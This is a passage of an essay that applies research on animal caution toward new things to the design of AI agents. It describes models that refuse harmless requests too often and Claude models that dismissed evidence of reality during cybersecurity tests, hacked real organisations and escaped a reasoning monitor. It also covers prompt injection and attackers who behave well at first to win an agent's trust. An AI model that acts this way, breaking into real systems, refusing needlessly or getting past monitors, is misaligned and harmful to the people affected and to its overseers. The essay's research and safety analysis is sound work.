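| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

With the firm instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 were about equally safe, but GPT-5 was nearly twice as helpful and abandoned far fewer tasks. GPT-5 had better judgement, so it could be safe with less caution. Similarly, in the earlier table of bell curves, an animal that can tell harmful things from safe ones needs to avoid much less. The models tested are all more than a year old, and newer ones may need the instruction less.

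The small loss of helpfulness is weaker evidence than it seems, because every task contained a hidden risk and the simulator was set up to make failure likely. A model that quit was therefore usually giving up a task it would have done badly. A novel object test has the opposite limitation, because its objects are all harmless. To measure how much the instruction reduces helpfulness, researchers would have to include ordinary tasks with no hidden risk and count how many the models abandoned. A model that took the instruction literally might abandon most of them, since it can rarely rule out every bad consequence.

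### Refusing too much

Language models sometimes raise false alarms by refusing harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill, or stop, a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of them. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. This suggests that developers had mostly made the models more cautious, rather than better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Neither study tested the models of 2026, but both show why a low rate of harmful answers is not enough to show that a model is well calibrated.

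Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, addressed both errors in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave. When announcing it, Anthropic explained that it mostly preferred broad principles to specific rules, because people can apply rules badly in situations the rule-writers did not anticipate. It kept fixed prohibitions for some especially high-stakes behaviour, where predictability matters more.

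In the constitution itself, Anthropic does not treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it regards excessive caution as a real drawback. It also wants Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, since that is usually when stopping to ask a person is most worth the delay. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask without halting all its work. In the terms used above, Claude should ask when pL is large and try to keep c small. This is what Anthropic wants, and a model may not behave that way.

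### Explaining the evidence away

All these remedies rely on the agent or its designers recognising that a situation is unfamiliar or dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had evidence of this and discounted it. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into a target system. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

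In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. Researchers showed fresh copies of one model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. When researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

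By the berry rule, the model did not need to be sure that the company was real before stopping. If breaking into a real company does 50 times as much harm as finishing an exercise does good, a 2% chance that the company is real is enough reason to stop. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

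The same bias can make the safeguards around a model fail. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that nothing was real. Anthropic had also never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

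When Anthropic built a simulated copy of that incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after saying that the environment was a simulation, which was true this time. The test therefore cannot show how often they would have stopped if the system had been real.

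## Whether the animal evidence carries over to artificial agents

The berry rule applies to anything that must act or hold back without knowing whether a new thing is harmful. A bird with a strange berry and a software agent with an unfamiliar file can both accept something harmful or avoid something harmless, and their past experience is little help with things they have never met. If the reasons for caution are the same, what biologists have learned about when caution is useful should help people who design agents.

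Some agents also fall into something like a learning trap. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents had 50 rounds to pass work to either of two other agents, one better than the other. Over 30 runs, they usually settled on a partner within the first few rounds and kept it to the end, in many runs the worse one. A standard algorithm that gives extra credit to options it has seldom tried mostly found the better partner. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training can strengthen this habit. Language models trained to choose among options with uncertain payoffs lost less overall than the untrained model but were more likely to abandon the best option for good.

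Nothing in these experiments could hurt the agents, so the results are evidence of too little exploration, not of excessive fear. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) comes closer to fear. It describes a simulated forager that can learn to avoid a whole strategy after one disastrous plan. But the forager's designers built in the mechanism that spreads avoidance from the plan to the strategy, so the simulation shows only that such a phobia is possible.

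### Mice and an agent in the same maze

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a reinforcement-learning agent on the same task. Eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them and blasted air at any mouse it caught. The agent did the task in a simulation of the arena, gaining 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 if the robot caught it. Like the mice, it could see the robot only when nothing blocked the view.

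The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%, but they behaved differently. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agent's did. One air blast made a mouse avoid the robot from then on, whereas the agent usually needed several.

| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that began with waiting | 28% | 0% | 32% |
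| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 21% | 86% |

Han and colleagues correctly conclude that the standard agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation, but it had little reason to have one, since a capture lost only as many points as a drink gained. If every failed run meant one capture, the agent averaged 0.6 points a run and the mice would have averaged 0.72, but the agent's runs were half as long, so it earned more per step. The mice's method would earn more per step only if a capture lost at least three times as many points as a drink gained. Capture by a real predator would be far worse than that, but the agent's boldness suited the scoring its designers had given it.

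To produce the modified agent, the researchers first multiplied the penalty for captures by 200 when the agent replayed them in training. This led it to use more varied paths and keep closer to the walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance. The agent began to wait after the researchers added a penalty for situations in which its estimates differed widely between actions, as they did when the robot came near.

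Han and colleagues also tried penalising surprise, the closest of these methods to neophobia. This did not make the agent wait, and it undid some of the benefit of the larger capture penalty. They suggest that a penalty on every surprise also discourages good surprises, such as escaping from danger to safety. This is some evidence against giving agents a plain dislike of novelty, though it comes from one task and one rough measure of surprise.

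An agent can behave like a mouse and still have the wrong level of caution for its task. The mice kept close to the walls even after they had mastered the maze, probably because rodents inherit the habit. The researchers also found that too large a penalty could make the agent overcautious, and the mouse behavior doesn't show how large the penalty should be for a different task.

Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4 steer the simulated mouse. The model wrote that it was moving cautiously towards the goal, but it entered the arena without hesitating. There were few trials, and newer models have replaced this one, but the mismatch is a reason to judge an agent's caution by its actions.

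### Mice approaching a new object

The mice in the maze knew what they were afraid of, but Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) tested novelty itself by putting an unfamiliar object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. Every mouse first approached the object nose first with its tail behind it, a posture the researchers associate with assessing risk. Some later relaxed and let their tails come near the object, while others never did.

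Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, classed 12 of these mice as brave, five as intermediate and nine as timid. They explained the differences with a model in which each mouse weighs what it might learn against the chance that a predator will notice it. The model has three main parts:

- **Expected danger.** The mouse assumes that the longer it stays at the object, the likelier a predator is to notice it. Each safe visit lowers its estimate of the danger, including the danger of longer visits.
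- **The urge to explore.** This runs down while the mouse is at the object and builds up again while it is away.
- **Risk aversion.** The mouse gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

To illustrate the third part, suppose a visit gains a mouse 1 unit in 99 cases out of 100 and loses it 50 in the other. The average gain is 0.49, so a mouse that goes by averages should visit. A mouse that considers only the worst tenth of outcomes averages one loss of 50 with nine gains of 1, which gives a loss of 4.1, so it stays away.

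In the model, a brave mouse makes short visits, finds that nothing happens, and stays longer. A timid mouse also makes short visits, but its urge to explore runs out before its estimate of the danger falls far enough for it to stay longer, so it misses the evidence that longer visits would provide. The timid mice did keep returning, and the model predicts they would eventually relax, though this might take a very long time.

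The model reproduces most of the pattern, but it has nine adjustable numbers for each mouse, and the researchers fitted it to behaviour they already had. Akiti and colleagues had explained the same data with a simpler kind of learning that involves no planning. Shen and Dayan also could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or was more averse to risk, the same ambiguity McKay and Efferson found in cautious behaviour generally.

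The distinction matters more to a designer than to a biologist watching mice, because someone who builds an agent from explicit parts can choose between the two kinds of caution. An agent that starts with a pessimistic estimate will become less cautious as it accumulates safe experience, whereas a risk-averse one will still avoid a gamble after it has learned the exact odds. A large language model's caution emerges from training, so its designer, much like the biologist, cannot simply choose one.

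### When other people bear the harm

A sparrow that eats a poisonous berry is harmed by its own mistake, but when an artificial agent deletes the wrong records, the harm falls on the people who needed them. The berry rule still works if L includes everyone's losses, but the effect of hunger is harder to transfer. A starving bird is right to accept a 9% risk instead of 2%, because the bird that might be poisoned is also the one that needs the meal. When an agent is close to a deadline, finishing is worth more to its user, so a simple sum of gains and losses would also justify more risk. But a bystander who might be harmed gets none of the benefit and has not agreed to the risk.

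Artificial agents also lack a natural correction for too little caution. Quolls that attack cane toads die, but an agent that harms strangers carries on unless somebody reports the harm and changes the agent.

Refusing can also harm the person who asked. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes this harm in a test of when language models should answer questions. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −L, where L depends on how serious the mistake would be. Refusing an answerable question scores −2, because the user must look for help elsewhere. If L is 50, the model should answer when its chance of being wrong is below about 6%. Without the penalty for refusing, the limit would be about 2%.

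Among the 20 models tested, more capable models did not reliably make better decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and refused 62% of the questions that called for a refusal. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered only 62% of the answerable questions but refused 92% of those that called for a refusal, and it scored higher overall, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, half of the questions called for a refusal, which favours cautious models, and language models estimated how serious each mistake would be.

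### Caution without generations of deaths

Natural selection gave animals some caution before they had any experience. Artificial agents have not gone through this selection, and telling them the stakes is a poor substitute. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 times as much as a right one gained. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose.

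A model can also decline often without taking the stakes into account. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told small open models to answer only if they were at least 75% sure. Adding a line that limited them to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so these models were responding to the wording. Moon notes that four leading models in an earlier test did decline more as the threshold rose, though at high thresholds they still did worse than if they had declined every question.

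Training can make a model more cautious. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles, giving 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty varied between copies. The copy trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copy with a penalty of 1 got fewer than 2% wrong, but it declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. The copy with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

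Each copy did well only when the stakes were close to those it had trained for. The copy trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points when errors lost nothing, but −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The island quolls had the same problem. A single model that was told the penalty in its instructions adjusted only slightly.

Training can therefore partly substitute for natural selection, and it can go out of date in the same way. A particular difficulty is that past experience can give a misleading base rate. A quoll that has met only harmless frogs has no reason to expect a poisonous one, and an agent that has practised only in simulations may likewise learn to expect that nothing it does is real.

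### When every copy makes the same mistake

Some great tits accept a new food at once while others refuse it, so a new poison is unlikely to harm the whole population. By contrast, a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misjudging a new kind of file. If 1,000 different agents each had that chance independently, about 100 would go wrong. If 1,000 copies reason identically, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all of them will go wrong.

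Real copies are less uniform than this, since they share a bias but don't always make the same choice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had language models and people choose repeatedly between two options that paid equally well. The models nearly always began with the same option, but separate runs then varied widely, and many stuck to one option or the other. Mohamadi and colleagues used this variation by giving a model the same puzzle again when it declined to answer, which raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%.

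The lesson about small trials changes when an agent has many copies. The limit on a trial must apply to all the copies together, since small harms from each copy's trial may add up to a great deal of harm. Suppose 1,000 copies will each meet the same new tool once, the tool has a 10% chance of being harmful, and each use gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 50 if it is not. If all the copies use it at once, they lose 4,100 units on average. If all refuse, they gain nothing. If one copy tries it first and the rest follow only if nothing goes wrong, they gain 895 on average.

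Sharing results among copies of an agent also has a drawback. When a bird gives up a good food after a bad first taste, only that bird is misled, but if one copy's bad luck becomes a rule for all of them, none will discover the mistake.

Designers can also create variety deliberately. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to the copy trained with a penalty of 10, and whenever a copy declined, they gave the puzzle to a bolder one. This produced 88% correct answers in an average of 2.2 attempts per puzzle. Shen and Dayan suggest that animal groups may benefit from a similar mixture, in which timid individuals learn by watching bold ones.

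### Asking someone who knows

An artificial agent can often ask a person whether an action is safe, so it should sometimes ask at levels of risk where an animal would do best to refuse. The closest equivalent in animals is more limited, such as a rat learning about a food from the breath of another rat that has eaten it. Suppose there is a 3% chance that an action is harmful, a safe action gains 1, a harmful one loses 50, and asking loses 0.2 in time and attention. Acting without asking loses 0.53 on average, and refusing gains nothing. Asking first gains 0.77 on average, provided the person answers correctly.

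| Choice | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 50 | −0.53 |
| Refuse | – | 0 |
| Ask, then act only if the answer is "safe" | 0.97 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.77 |

Asking is the best choice whenever c is below both pL and (1 − p)B, which here are 1.5 and 0.97.

The calculation assumes that the person knows the answer. If the person approves every safe action but also a share m of the harmful ones, the result falls to 0.77 − 1.5m, so asking is better than refusing only if the person catches at least about half of the harmful actions. If the person approves everything, the result is −0.73, which is worse than acting without asking. Plaut and colleagues' proof has the same limit, since their agent learns to avoid catastrophe only about as well as its mentor does.

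Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. One of the company's remedies is to have Claude present its whole plan for approval before it starts, so that the person makes one considered decision instead of dozens of hurried ones. The company also reports that Claude stops to check in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but it does not show that Claude asks at the right moments.

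People may also watch hard tasks less closely. In Anthropic's data, as described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 87% of Claude's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that combines something close to neophobia with asking a mentor for help. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a huge loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward drops too low. It also does so at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

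Researchers have studied an artificial agent that lets a mentor take over on randomly chosen turns. They proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor will be the first to do anything unprecedented that a simple enough rule can describe. The random turns also guard against learning traps, because the mentor can try options that the agent avoids. But the agent is a mathematical idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

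### Danger that looks familiar

Wariness of novelty does not help against a danger that looks ordinary. In prompt injection, for example, attackers can hide instructions to an agent in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day has no reason to find another one unusual.

Animals also face deception. Harmful prey can look like harmless prey, and people hide poison in food that rats like. But a human attacker can study a particular artificial agent and change tactics within hours, while the agent may stay the same for months.

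Such an attacker can also exploit habituation. Suppose 10% of the sources an agent deals with are hostile, and a hostile source reveals itself in half of its encounters. After five harmless encounters, the chance that a source is hostile falls to about 0.3%. But if half of the hostile sources behave well for the first ten encounters, the chance after five is still over 5%, well above the 2% at which the agent should stop. Shen and Dayan point out that a clever predator could exploit their mice in the same way, by waiting until the mice decided the object was safe.

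Designers can limit what an agent can do, so that a successful deception causes less harm. Anthropic says that its safeguards cannot guarantee protection from prompt injection, and advises customers to consider carefully which tools and data they give an agent. Such limits reduce L in the berry rule without requiring the agent to recognise the danger.

### The lessons that survive

| Lesson | Animal finding behind it | What changes for agents | Support from agents |
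|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold by the stakes | Starlings eat more toxic prey when food is short | L must include harm to other people | Experiments |
| Set it by the base rate of danger too | Cichlids become wary of new things after four days of alarm cues | Training may give a misleading base rate | Analogy only |
| Keep first trials small | Rats eat little of a new food, and mice make short first visits | The limit must cover all copies together | Analogy only |
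| Let caution fall with safe experience | Guppies stop reacting to a new odour that proves harmless | Attackers can fake safe experience | Proofs, but no experiments |
| Keep checking avoided options | Timid mice learn little about the danger of long visits | A person or a single copy can do the checking | Experiments with harmless options, and a proof for dangerous ones |

The first lesson is best supported for training, because models trained with different penalties made different decisions and usually did best at stakes close to those they had trained for. The evidence for the last lesson is that agents that stopped checking often stayed with the worse partner, while the algorithm that kept checking usually found the better one. But checking was safe in that setting. An agent that tried a destructive command again out of curiosity would be dangerous, and only the proof about mentors addresses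 that case.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether small trials help artificial agents. They could give several groups of agents the same unfamiliar tools, some of which damage data in a simulated company, and let only some groups try each tool on a copy of one file first. If the lesson carries over, those groups should finish more work and do less damage. They should also include tools that damage data only after many uses, since a small trial would miss the danger, much as a rat's first small taste can fail to reveal a slow poison.
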